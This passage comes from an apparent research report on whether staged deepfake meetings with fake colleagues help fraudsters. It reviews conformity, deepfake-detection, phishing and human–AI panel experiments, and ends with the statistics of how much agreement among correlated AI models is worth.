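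Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the research on converging answers, argues more broadly in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are not gullible. He says they consider whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether a claim fits what they already know, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. The alleged New York scheme is consistent with this if only around 1% of the companies it targeted paid.

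### How fraudsters fake independence

The findings are compatible if people roughly know how much independent agreement is worth, and may even undervalue it, but are poor at judging whether agreement is independent. They do better when the connection between sources is simple or they see it repeatedly. Otherwise they have to rely on whether the sources look independent.

The psychologist David Wilder identified one of those appearances in 1977. His participants watched videos of people giving their opinions. Speakers who seemed to belong to separate groups were more persuasive than the same number of speakers from a single group. Giving separate groups more weight is sensible, because members of one group may have talked each other into a view. This tendency may also help explain why adding confederates beyond the third made so little difference in Asch's experiment, if participants saw them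 all as one group.

But people who follow this rule are vulnerable to anyone who can make one group look like two. A chief executive and an outside lawyer have different employers and professional duties, so they look more independent than two managers from the same office. If Wilder's result applies to fraud, a relay with two impostors could be more persuasive than the number of impostors suggests. We can't test this with the documented cases, because we never see the same victim approached both by impostors who seem independent and by impostors who seem to belong to one group.

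Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, analyse a similar weakness with a mathematical model in which one owner controls several news outlets. Readers know how informative each outlet is, but don't realise that the owner coordinates the outlets' stories. The owner can therefore manipulate readers' beliefs, and becomes more powerful with each additional outlet. Adding a fake colleague to a call costs far less than buying a newspaper.

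Participants in the correlation neglect experiments could see that the reports shared a source but failed to allow for it. Many fraud victims did not make this mistake, because they had no information that the source was shared. A clerk who falsely believes that five real colleagues have each considered a payment independently could apply Bayes' rule perfectly, reach odds of 1,024 to 1 and still send the money to a fraudster.

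In other cases, victims could see the connection. The sender of the suspicious email also invited the hypothetical clerk to the video call. In the alleged New York scheme, the supposed chief executive told the employee which lawyer to contact. The laboratory evidence applies most directly to victims like these, who had the clue they needed but may not have thought about what it meant.

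## How much of the frauds' success does the group explain?

The Arup fraud is the best-known evidence that a fake group can override a person's caution. The employee suspected phishing, but sent the money after joining a call with fakes of familiar colleagues. The fake colleagues may have helped by vouching for the chief financial officer's identity, endorsing the payment or making it awkward to object. But the fraud might have worked without them. Perhaps a good fake of the chief financial officer alone would have fooled the employee, or a superior's request for secrecy was enough, or the company's payment controls were weak.

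### What the group did in each case

The Arup employee reportedly suspected phishing, which is mainly a doubt about who sent the message. Seeing the chief financial officer on the call would have answered that doubt directly, and seeing other colleagues there would have reinforced the answer. Vouching therefore fits the reports at least as well as pressure to agree does. Endorsement may have helped too, since a secret transaction can look odd whoever asks for it, and the participants reportedly seemed to support the request.

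Embarrassment could explain why the employee asked no questions in the meeting, but it is a poor explanation for the 15 transfers he made afterwards. Once the fraudster had ended the call, nobody was watching the employee, and he could have phoned head office in private, as he eventually did. He may still have been reluctant to question the chief financial officer, but he could have felt that way if the officer had been the only other person on the call.

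In the 2025 Singapore case, two impostors had prepared the finance director before he saw the group, and he had no reported doubts for the meeting to overcome. In the 2026 case, the request for money came after the meeting, so the dignitaries seem to have vouched for an event more than for a payment.

Fideuram's chairman never faced a group, so he did not have to contradict several people at once, but the lawyer's call gave him a second, apparently separate source for the deal. The OPCOPRO chat groups relied even more on endorsement, because their members were strangers who could neither confirm a familiar person's identity nor give the victim orders. Even in that scheme, the fraudsters also used fake websites and an app that displayed invented profits.

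The Missouri house buyer and Massimo Moratti each apparently fell for a single impostor, so a fraud can succeed without a group, though adding one might still improve its chances.

### Could one good fake have been enough?

People are poor at recognising deepfakes even when researchers ask them to try. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers, covering 86,155 participants. According to the preprint, *As good as chance*, overall accuracy was 55.5%, when guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, and the margin of error included chance in each case.

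Some newer studies report better results. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people listened to real recordings and fakes from 138 voice systems. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) asked people whether videos were real. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) asked participants whether the speaker in a video was the person named, which is closer to what an employee has to judge on a call.

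| Study | Material | Correct on fakes | Correct on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices, all systems | 71% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices from commercial systems only | 61% | Not applicable |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos | 72% | 79% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Videos of a named person, several categories | 68% to 92% | 72% to 98% |

These figures probably overstate what an unsuspecting employee would notice. Players of the listening game knew they were looking for fakes, could replay each clip as often as they liked, and learned the right answer after every round, whereas an employee on a call is trying to follow a conversation about a payment.

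People also cannot rely on feeling unsure when they are being deceived. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were as confident in their judgments of deepfakes as in those of real videos, though less accurate on the deepfakes.

Knowing the person shown might help people spot a deepfake, since *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes) lists familiarity among the things that affect accuracy. The paper also reports that attempts to improve detection had mixed results. Diel and colleagues, however, found that methods such as feedback and AI support raised average accuracy to 65%, which would still leave people wrong about one time in three.

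Greater suspicion may not help either. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar study from 2021 and found that people recognised fakes about as often as before but recognised real speech less often (64% of the time, down from 73%). The two studies used different recordings and volunteers, so the change may not be entirely due to growing distrust. Still, a company that merely tells its staff to be suspicious could lead them to doubt real colleagues while still accepting some fake ones.

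All of these studies used recordings rather than live calls. The fraudsters also played recordings at Arup and in the 2026 Singapore meeting, so this limitation matters more for Fideuram, where the false lawyer had to sustain a telephone conversation with the chairman.

One convincing imitation could therefore have been enough at Arup. Each extra participant gives the victim another chance to notice something wrong. If an employee had a 10% chance of noticing each fake, independently of the others, one impostor would go unnoticed 90% of the time, but a group of five only 59% of the time. The added risk is probably smaller in practice, since fakes made with the same software tend to share flaws and silent participants reveal little. Still, a group helps the fraudster only if it makes the fraud persuasive enough to outweigh that risk.

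### Is authority more persuasive than a crowd?

An employee who believes that the chief financial officer is real may simply do as the officer asks. Most of the nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a single unknown doctor on the telephone. Phishing trials offer a more modern test because researchers can compare appeals to authority with appeals to social proof.

Social proof was the least effective persuasion tactic in *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015). The researchers showed 121 students in South Australia 12 emails and asked whether the link in each was safe to click. The emails were genuine, ordinary phishing or spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient), and each used authority, scarcity, social proof or no persuasion tactic.

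The researchers scored how well students could tell fraudulent emails from genuine ones. A score of 1 means the students separated the two perfectly, and 0.5 means they could not tell them apart at all.

| Tactic in the email | Score for spear-phishing | Score for ordinary phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Scarcity | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| No tactic | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Social proof | 0.67 | 0.90 |

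Students were best at spotting the fraud when the email mentioned what other people were doing. However, each combination of tactic and email type appeared in only one email, so the wording may explain the result. One email used social proof by claiming that over 1,000 of the students' peers would study abroad, which sounds more like an advertisement than a colleague's approval. Emails that appealed to authority did not reliably fool more students than emails that used no tactic, either.

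Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion*, found the opposite. They asked 651 people in Britain and the Gulf states how likely they would be to install an app that a member of their online group had written. Social proof had the largest effect of the six tactics tested, raising the average answer on a six-point scale by 1.77 points in the British sample and 2.03 in the Gulf sample. Authority raised it by 1.54 and 1.75 points.

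The comparison favored social proof. In one version, about 500 members had installed the app, including some of the participant's friends, and they had reported that it was fun and useful. In the other, about five had installed it and nobody had commented. The first version therefore added friends and good reviews as well as more installations. Participants also risked nothing by saying they would install an imaginary app.

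Trials that send fake phishing emails to people's real inboxes are more realistic, but their results on authority conflict. Butavicius and colleagues describe two earlier trials: authority was the most effective tactic in one and the least effective in the other. In the latter, reported in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent messages to more than 2,600 people and found them more vulnerable to tactics that gave them a sense of choice.

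*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger workplace trial, in which about 1,300 employees of 20 companies received over 13,000 emails during one year. Employees did something unsafe, such as clicking a link, in response to 5.1% of the emails. Authority and urgency had no measurable effect. Appeals for help and emails that seemed to come from inside the company drew slightly more unsafe responses than others, but even the strongest of these cues explained only about half a percent of the variation in employees' responses.

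That trial is weak evidence against a chief executive's power to persuade, because the emails the researchers classed as authoritative included notices from the delivery company DHL and the video service Zoom. The story in each email also seems to have mattered more than the tactic. An email about a "quick approval" fooled 10.6% of recipients, while one with the line "Can you assist me with this?" fooled 0.8%, although both used the recipient's details, appeared to come from inside the organization and appealed for help.

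Impersonating one familiar person can be very effective, even without a group. *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* describes an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 16% of people fell for an email from a stranger and 72% fell for one that seemed to come from a friend. The general pattern is less clear. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed 48 papers and found that, across studies, messages from strangers succeeded more often than those from trusted senders. They suspected that differences in study design could explain this, and only eight of the papers clearly described a control group.

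Researchers have tested social proof less often than authority, partly because criminals seldom use it in email. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) analysed 200 phishing emails and found authority in 116 and social proof in 7. An email that mentions other people's approval is also a much weaker imitation of a group than a call on which those people appear. The trials are therefore not a good reason to think that authority influences people more than the group does in a staged meeting.

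### What secrecy adds

None of these trials tested secrecy, which features in most of the company frauds. Secrecy could explain the delay that awkwardness can't, because an employee who thinks a deal is confidential has a reason not to consult colleagues even after a call has ended and nobody is watching.

Secrecy can also make an employee rely on the fake group. Someone who can't discuss a deal with real colleagues may still discuss it with the supposed lawyer or the others on the call, because they already know about it. The fraudster has then replaced people who might object with people who won't. This would make secrecy and simulated consensus more effective together than either is alone, but this can't be confirmed from the cases because the fraudsters so often used both.

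### The part played by payment controls

At the New York investment firm, the employee allegedly fell for the deception, but another department stopped the payment. A company with weaker controls could have lost the money.

We can't tell from public accounts of the Arup case who else, if anyone, had to approve the 15 transfers. Arup may have had no second approver, the second approver may have trusted the first, as apparently happened at Fideuram, or the fraudsters may have deceived both.

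Weak controls explain how a persuaded employee can lose a company's money, but not why the employee was persuaded. A fraud could depend on both a convincing group and a missing check, so that removing either would have prevented it. It would therefore be misleading to attribute one percentage of the loss to the group and the rest to poor controls.

### Why more cases would not settle it

In four of the documented cases, a staged video call led to a payment. That would be a 40% success rate if fraudsters had staged ten such calls, but only 0.1% if they had staged 4,000. We don't know how many calls failed, because failed attempts rarely become public.

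The successful cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of group size. Fraudsters who hope to steal tens of millions may spend more time researching the company, choose a better-placed victim and stage a larger meeting. Larger meetings would then be associated with larger losses even if the extra participants persuaded nobody.

The victims' explanations may also be unreliable. The Arup employee's account comes to us through the police and the press, and he gave it after learning of the fraud. A person who has lost $25 million has an understandable reason to emphasise how convincing everyone looked. Even honest accounts can be wrong about causes. Asch's participants denied that an ally had made them independent, although people with an ally made far fewer errors.

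### An experiment on extra participants

A direct test would involve employees who can make payments at companies that already run phishing exercises. Researchers would randomly assign them to a video call with one fake executive, with the same executive and four silent colleagues, or with the executive and four colleagues who support the payment. The executive's words and the reason for the payment would be the same in each version, and researchers would block any transfers.

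Comparing the version with one executive to the version with four silent colleagues would show whether the mere presence of others helps the fraud. Comparing silent colleagues to supportive ones would show whether spoken endorsement adds anything. To remove vouching, the researchers could repeat all three versions with a real executive who had agreed to take part and whose identity each employee had confirmed beforehand. Any remaining effect of the colleagues would then have to come from endorsement or awkwardness. Giving half the employees a private way to query the request during the call would help separate those two.

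The researchers should record whether employees check the request through a channel of their own, as well as whether they pay. An employee might pay after a proper check, so only payment without one would show that the group had suppressed checking.

Such a trial would need many participants if the effect were modest. If 10% of employees paid after meeting one impostor and 15% paid after meeting five, researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 per group would be enough. Companies might also hesitate to deceive hundreds of their staff with imitations of their executives.

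Existing experiments cover only parts of this question. Asch varied the number of people who disagreed with a participant, but nobody could check the answer. Jagatic and colleagues imitated one familiar person rather than a group. Abuelezz and colleagues varied how many others had apparently accepted a request, but measured only what people said they would do.

### How much weight each explanation deserves

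The evidence is strongest for people's inability to recognise a good fake. Dozens of experiments support it, and every fraud with a cloned voice or face depended on it. It explains why an impostor could pass as a real executive, but not why a victim who believed the executive was real never asked anyone else about the payment.

Authority and secrecy together probably best explain why the company frauds succeeded. This explanation is graded no higher than "probable" because the phishing trials had conflicting results on authority and didn't test secrecy. Weak payment controls very likely contributed to some of the losses, but outsiders know too little about most of the companies to say which.

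The group plausibly helped by vouching for the main impostor, especially at Arup, where the employee had doubts about identity and then lost them. But nobody has measured how much four extra faces add to the effect of one convincing face, and it could be almost nothing.

Endorsement is also a plausible explanation for the success of the staged meetings. It is somewhat more likely to have mattered in the relays, where the lawyer seemed to be an independent source, and it is the leading explanation for any success the investment chat groups had.

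Awkwardness is a weak explanation for why victims didn't check. It may have kept some of them quiet during a call, but most of them had hours or days alone to check afterward. The victims of the relays and the chat groups never had to challenge a roomful of people.

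## Do people conform to groups of AI systems?

People who disagree with several AI systems don't risk offending a colleague, so if they follow the group anyway, they are probably treating its agreement as evidence. These experiments can therefore help to distinguish believing a group from agreeing with it to avoid awkwardness. They suggest that people do follow groups of AI systems, most clearly on hard factual questions, and that people do so less when one system dissents. But some participants also felt pressure to agree, although they knew they were dealing with software.

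### Robots in Asch's experiment

Researchers first replaced Asch's confederates with robots. *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) used four robots and, for comparison, four people. Participants conformed to the people but not measurably to the robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) also found that adults conformed to human peers but resisted robots, while children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots. According to Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure*, 43 children took the test one at a time, each with three small humanoid robots.

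Adults can see for themselves which of Asch's lines match, so they don't much need a robot's opinion. They were more willing to follow robots when the answer was less certain. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), participants at first conformed about as often as Asch's had, but many stopped after the robots chose an incorrect answer. We would expect this if they had been relying on the robots for information, because a visible mistake makes a source less credible.

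Three of the same researchers later had 63 people play a subjective game with three robots and counted how often the players changed their first answers. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, they concluded that robots cause both informational and normative conformity.

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) describes the findings on robot groups as inconsistent. It also cites research in which people preferred to follow human teammates, and took a robot's advice mainly when they thought little depended on it. If that holds for software too, people would probably be more cautious about an AI group's advice on a large payment than in a game.

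### Panels of AI advisers

The most detailed experiment with AI advisers is in Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked each to make 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s had earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again.

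For each case, participants read a short profile and made a prediction alone. They then read predictions and brief explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and gave a final answer. The advisers were decision trees (a simple kind of statistical model), and the language model GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but they were not all right on the same ones. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing advice.

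The next table shows how often participants kept a correct first answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

| Wrong advice came from | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 49% | 73% | 56% |
| Three advisers, all agreeing | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Three advisers, one dissenting | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Five advisers, all agreeing | 20% | 58% | 44% |
| Five advisers, one dissenting | 51% | 50% | 62% |
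| Five advisers, two dissenting | 68% | 84% | 67% |

Three advisers who were all wrong led people to abandon a correct answer much more often than a single wrong adviser did. When one of the three dissented, people were at least as likely to keep their answer as with only one adviser.

Each question had only two possible answers, so a lone dissenter always took the participant's side. The result resembles the one Asch got when another person gave the correct answer. It doesn't show whether a dissenter with a third, equally wrong answer would also reduce conformity, as one did in Asch's experiment.

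With three advisers, a dissenter had a statistically significant effect in all three tasks. With five, the only significant difference was in the income task, between unanimous panels and those with two dissenters. In the reoffending task, people kept the right answer slightly less often with one dissenter among the five than with none.

Some of these averages are also shaky. Judging by how widely participants' scores vary, a few of them probably come from about twenty people or fewer, many of whom saw only one or two such cases.

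### Were people wrong to follow the panel?

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, though Tsuchiya and Baba call it overreliance. If a participant who is right 64% of the time disagrees with one adviser who is right 70% of the time, the odds favour the adviser by only about 1.3 to 1. The odds are the same if three such advisers split two to one against the participant, since the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. If three independent advisers all disagree with the participant, the odds in their favour are about 7 to 1.

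Participants behaved roughly as these odds suggest. When they disagreed with a single adviser, they switched to its answer in 54% of cases in the income task, 33% in the reoffending task and 43% in the dating task. They switched slightly less often to the majority answer of a divided panel of three (44%, 28% and 35%), and much more often to the answer of a unanimous one (84%, 56% and 63%).

Unanimity also helped people correct their mistakes. When a participant was wrong and a unanimous panel of three was right, the participant switched 90% of the time in the income task and more than half the time in the other two. With a divided panel, participants switched 46% of the time in the income task and about a third of the time in the others. Across all cases where participants and the panel first disagreed, people's final answers were at least as accurate with a unanimous panel as with a divided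 one.

In the reoffending and dating tasks, people arguably followed unanimous panels too little, much like the players in the urn games who trusted their own draw too much. Some may have had other reasons for not following the panel. One participant in the reoffending task wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility."

However, odds of 7 to 1 in the advisers' favor are too high. Three independent advisers with 70% accuracy would all agree on 37% of cases, but the averages that Tsuchiya and Baba report imply that these panels agreed on between half and two thirds. The advisers had learned from the same 500 earlier cases and probably made some of the same mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers would have been.

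The researchers also showed each participant whatever the advisers happened to predict, rather than assigning unanimity at random. Advisers tend to agree when the profile points strongly to one answer, so when they were unanimous and wrong, the profile was probably misleading. A participant who had guessed correctly might have had good reason to doubt their answer even if no advisers had disagreed. A better test would show different people the same case, some with a unanimous panel and others with a divided one.

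### Larger and more human panels

Adding advisers had little effect overall. In two of the tasks, participants with three advisers were more accurate than those with one, but only by about three or four percentage points. Five advisers brought no reliable improvement over one. People switched to the majority's answer about as often whatever the size of the panel.

Five agreeing advisers may still be more persuasive than one. Larger panels disagree more often, so the overall averages mix unanimous advice with divided advice. When the panel was unanimous, people switched slightly more often for five advisers than for three (88%, 67% and 65% across the tasks). As in Asch's experiment, increasing the panel from one to three seems to have mattered more than increasing it from three to five.

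Tsuchiya and Baba also gave 88 of the participants three-adviser panels in which each adviser had a photograph of a face, a name and a conversational style. A separate group confirmed that these advisers seemed more human. Participants still followed them about as often as plain advisers, and were no more or less accurate.

That suggests that friendly names and faces in an interface may not increase conformity much on their own. It is weaker evidence about the staged video calls, where victims believed they were looking at real people.

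### Do people feel pressure from software?

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure. Their average ratings of how pushy the AI felt were between about 1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and they did not rate larger panels as pushier. A few described something like normative influence, including one who wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring".

The researchers also tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI was more intelligent, followed it more often. They calculated 18 correlations for panels of different sizes, and three were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so this is weak support for either kind of influence.

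Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found more signs of pressure. Just over 90 people chatted online with one, three or five AI agents about whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games make young people more violent. The agents supported the participant's view on one question and opposed it on the other. The full set of arguments was the same in every condition, whether one agent presented them all or several took turns.

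When the agents opposed them, people who faced three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved slightly away. People who faced five agents did not move significantly more than those who faced one, although they felt more pressure to agree.

Song and colleagues suggest that five opposing agents seemed overbearing and made people defend their independence. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and with about 30 people in each group, the difference between three and five agents may be due to chance. Three agents had a significant effect on people's opinions about video games but not about self-driving cars.

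In the participants' comments, one person in the single-agent group mentioned pressure, as did four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. A participant said that a message listing the agents who agreed "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". Another compared the agents to a high school clique.

A host agent had pointed out the agreement, and this announcement may have caused part of the effect. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups. Age may account for some of the increase, because younger people in the five-agent group tended to report more pressure.

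### Saying one thing and writing another

A better test of pressure is whether people give the group a different answer from the one they give in private. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 2026) tested this in Russia with 165 people, using moral dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

Some participants joined a video call with six confederates, who all contradicted the answers most people in a control group had chosen. Others heard similar answers from what they believed was an AI system but was actually an assistant playing recordings in a robotic voice. The supposed AI gave either a bare answer or one with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. Participants gave their own answers both aloud and on an individual form.

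| Source of the unusual answers | Spoken answers that differed from the form |
|---|---|
| Six people on a video call | 56% |
| AI that gave reasons | 2.6% |
| AI that gave no reasons | 0.8% |

More than half of what people said with the human group did not match what they wrote, whereas with the AI they almost always said what they wrote. One participant explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

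The AI that gave reasons nevertheless influenced people's answers about as much as the six people did, and more than the AI that gave none. Its influence therefore seems to have come mainly from its arguments. People who heard answers without reasons tended to dismiss them, and some suggested that the system had not been fully trained.

The comparison set six people against one AI, so it doesn't show how people respond to a group of AI systems. Six AI systems might have created some of the pressure that Song and colleagues found. The result is still a warning about staged meetings, because people on a video call with a unanimous group often went along in public without being convinced. However, they did disagree when a form let them do so privately. The Arup employee had similar privacy after the call but still paid.

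### Agreement that builds up

In most of these experiments, the group agreed from the start. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, also examined agreement that develops during a conversation. They put 127 people from the United Kingdom and the United States into group chats with three GPT-4o agents. Each chat had four rounds, and participants reported their opinion and confidence after every round.

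In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third condition started with the same split, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. Every participant discussed one factual question and one question about values, such as a policy preference.

Lee and Lee report that people's opinions on factual questions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. A lone dissenter slowed the movement. These results measure the size of the change in either direction, so they include people who became more attached to their first view. The researchers also sorted participants by how their opinions changed over time.

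| Agents' behaviour | Question | Strengthened first view | Moved towards the opposing view | Went back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | Factual | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| One opposed, two supported | Factual | 6 | 14 | 23 |
| Supporters changed sides | Factual | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| All three opposed | Values | 7 | 6 | 28 |
| One opposed, two supported | Values | 18 | 6 | 19 |
| Supporters changed sides | Values | 18 | 3 | 22 |

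Most people went back and forth, and unanimous opposition seems to have unsettled people more than it changed their minds. On factual questions, three opposing agents did not win over more people than one did. Ten of 41 participants moved steadily towards the opposing view when all three agents held it, compared with 14 of 43 when only one did.

Confidence rose early when all three agents were opposed. It rose later when the supporters changed sides, but by the last round it was clearly higher than among people who faced a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even when the information has not changed. An agent that changes sides appears to have been persuaded, and when a second one follows, the participant may conclude that they are switching because the argument is good.

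The confidence scores don't show which view people had become confident in. Among participants who saw the agents change sides on a factual question, as many strengthened their original view as moved towards the agents' view. Some participants grew suspicious when an agent switched without explaining why, and wondered whether it was just joining the majority or whether somebody had arranged the whole thing.

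Agreement that sounded scripted had a similar effect. When agents repeated each other or did not respond to what participants had written, people often inferred that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and held their own view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenting agent more because it seemed independent.

These participants were right to ask whether the agents were independent. But people might be less suspicious if a fraudster or a system gave each character its own arguments and manner.

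In Lee and Lee's experiment, some participants who strengthened their first view wrote that they had examined the agents' claims before deciding. Their comments are a rare sign of checking in these experiments. The other experiments mainly recorded whether people accepted the group's answer, as Asch's did, so they provide little information about whether AI agreement makes people less likely to look for their own evidence.

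### Watching an AI change its mind

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested how people respond when a single AI companion changes its mind. They had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that encouraged healthier eating. Some participants chatted with it alone. Others had an AI companion called Yuu, which also received the advice and was sceptical at first. In two conditions Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five rounds, and in another it never did.

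People said they became more accepting of the advice at about the moment Yuu accepted it. But in the first two rounds, while Yuu was doubtful, they had been less accepting than people with no companion. Part of the increase may therefore have been a reversal of the effect of Yuu's earlier doubt.

The overall change in people's attitudes supports this more modest reading. A persuaded Yuu that had first made friendly conversation with participants changed their attitudes about 0.6 points more on a five-point scale than an unpersuaded one. But the change was less than 0.3 points larger than with no companion, and that difference was not statistically significant. Without the friendly conversation, people with a persuaded Yuu changed slightly less than those with no companion.

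An unpersuaded Yuu, however, significantly reduced the change compared with no companion. This resembles Milgram's experiments, where peers who refused had a much larger effect than peers who urged obedience. It also fits the finding that one dissenting adviser can protect a correct answer. The advice here was sound, so a dissenting AI can weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad.

### Facts and values

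Song and colleagues disagree with Tsuchiya and Baba about why people follow a group of AI systems. The participants in Song and colleagues' study felt more pressure as the number of agents grew, but did not report treating the agreement as better evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that their participants did treat agreement as a sign of correctness, and the switching rates support this claim.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. There is a right answer to whether a defendant reoffended, so several advisers who usually get such questions right provide useful evidence. But whether society should allow self-driving cars depends partly on values, so a participant learns little from three agents that favour them beyond the arguments the agents give, especially if the participant assumes that all three run on the same model.

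In Lee and Lee's experiment, the same people answered a factual question and a question about values. The agents' pattern of agreement affected the factual answers more clearly. Across all conditions, 32 of the 127 participants moved steadily towards the opposing view on the factual question, compared with 15 on the question about values. Another 21 strengthened their first view on the factual question, compared with 43 on the question about values.

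Differences in how researchers measured influence may also explain some of the conflict. To detect informational influence, Song and colleagues asked participants, among other things, whether the agents' opinion had influenced their decision. People may not know whether it did, or may not like to admit it. Tsuchiya and Baba recorded what people did when the advisers agreed, which is more reliable, but the researchers did not control when the advisers agreed.

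Venerina and colleagues found that an AI could change people's answers to moral dilemmas if it gave reasons, so the distinction between factual and moral questions is not clear-cut. People may resist a majority's view on a question of values but still listen to an argument. Whether to approve a supplier's new bank details is mostly a factual question, the kind on which AI agreement has been most persuasive.

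### When people are in the minority

In all these experiments, each person faced the AI systems alone. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead placed AI agents among people in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, the software paired players at random and asked them to describe the same abstract shape. After each round, players saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

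The final descriptions were slightly more alike when an eighth of the players were AI agents than when everyone was human. They were less alike when a third or half were agents, because neither side fully adapted to the other. When three quarters were agents, the descriptions became more alike again, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, in terms of triangles and squares. People in the group with few agents had settled on images such as a sitting rabbit.

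Players later looked at some of their exchanges and guessed which partners had been AI. In groups where agents made up half the players or fewer, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. In the group with the most agents, they were more willing to adopt it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to conformity pressure, since people were generally more willing to adopt descriptions close to those the rest of the group was using.

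That group included only six people, and the experiment's 127 people were just enough for one group per condition, so another group with the same mix might have behaved differently. The six moved towards the final description but agreed with it less than people in the group with few agents did. The game rewarded matching other players, so they may have used the agents' description without believing it was better.

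## How much does it mean when several models agree?

People are more willing to follow several AI systems when the systems agree. Whether that is wise depends on how accurate the systems are and how likely they are to make the same mistakes.

### Three models, one answer

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, all three will be right on 34.3% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three will be wrong on 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time.

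If the three are copies of one model and always give the same answer, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single copy's answer.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose the models all rely on one shared guess for half the questions and answer the rest independently. A unanimous answer is then right about 76% of the time. Sharing a guess on half the questions therefore removes almost three quarters of the benefit of their agreement.

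An overseer who sees three matching answers can't tell which of these groups produced them. Knowing how often the models agree over many questions isn't enough either. The independent models would agree 37% of the time and the partly dependent ones 69%, but three independent models that were each right 95% of the time would agree on 86% of questions. Someone has to check the answers to find out whether the models agree because they are accurate or because they are alike.

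As with people's estimates, agreement means more when there are more ways to be wrong. If a question had four options and the independent models chose at random among the three wrong ones whenever they made a mistake, a unanimous answer would be right 99% of the time. Real models' wrong answers aren't random in this way.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers often describe a group's independence as an effective number of votes:

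Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. A correlation of 0 means one model's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means both are wrong on exactly the same questions. Nine models with r = 0.6 count as 9 ÷ 5.8, or about 1.6 votes. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ r, about 1.7 here. The three models that share a guess half the time have r = 0.5 and count as 1.5 votes.

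The formula comes from survey statistics and measures how much the share of models that are wrong varies from question to question. The share stays fairly steady when errors are independent, because they partly cancel out, but swings between almost none and almost all of the models when errors are correlated.

The formula treats the models as about equally accurate and every pair as equally correlated. These simplifications can make little difference. For the panel of nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the formula gave 2.18 effective votes, and a method that allows for unequal correlations gave 2.16.

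A more serious problem is that the formula is based only on pairs of models, whereas a unanimous mistake involves the whole group. For example, three models might face four equally common kinds of question, with all three right on the first kind and a different pair wrong on each of the others. Each model is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. So r is 0 and the models count as three full votes. In this case, they are right whenever all three agree. If every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right, the models would still count as three votes, but they would be wrong whenever all three agreed.

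Real models show a much milder version of this problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.1% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The observed rate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

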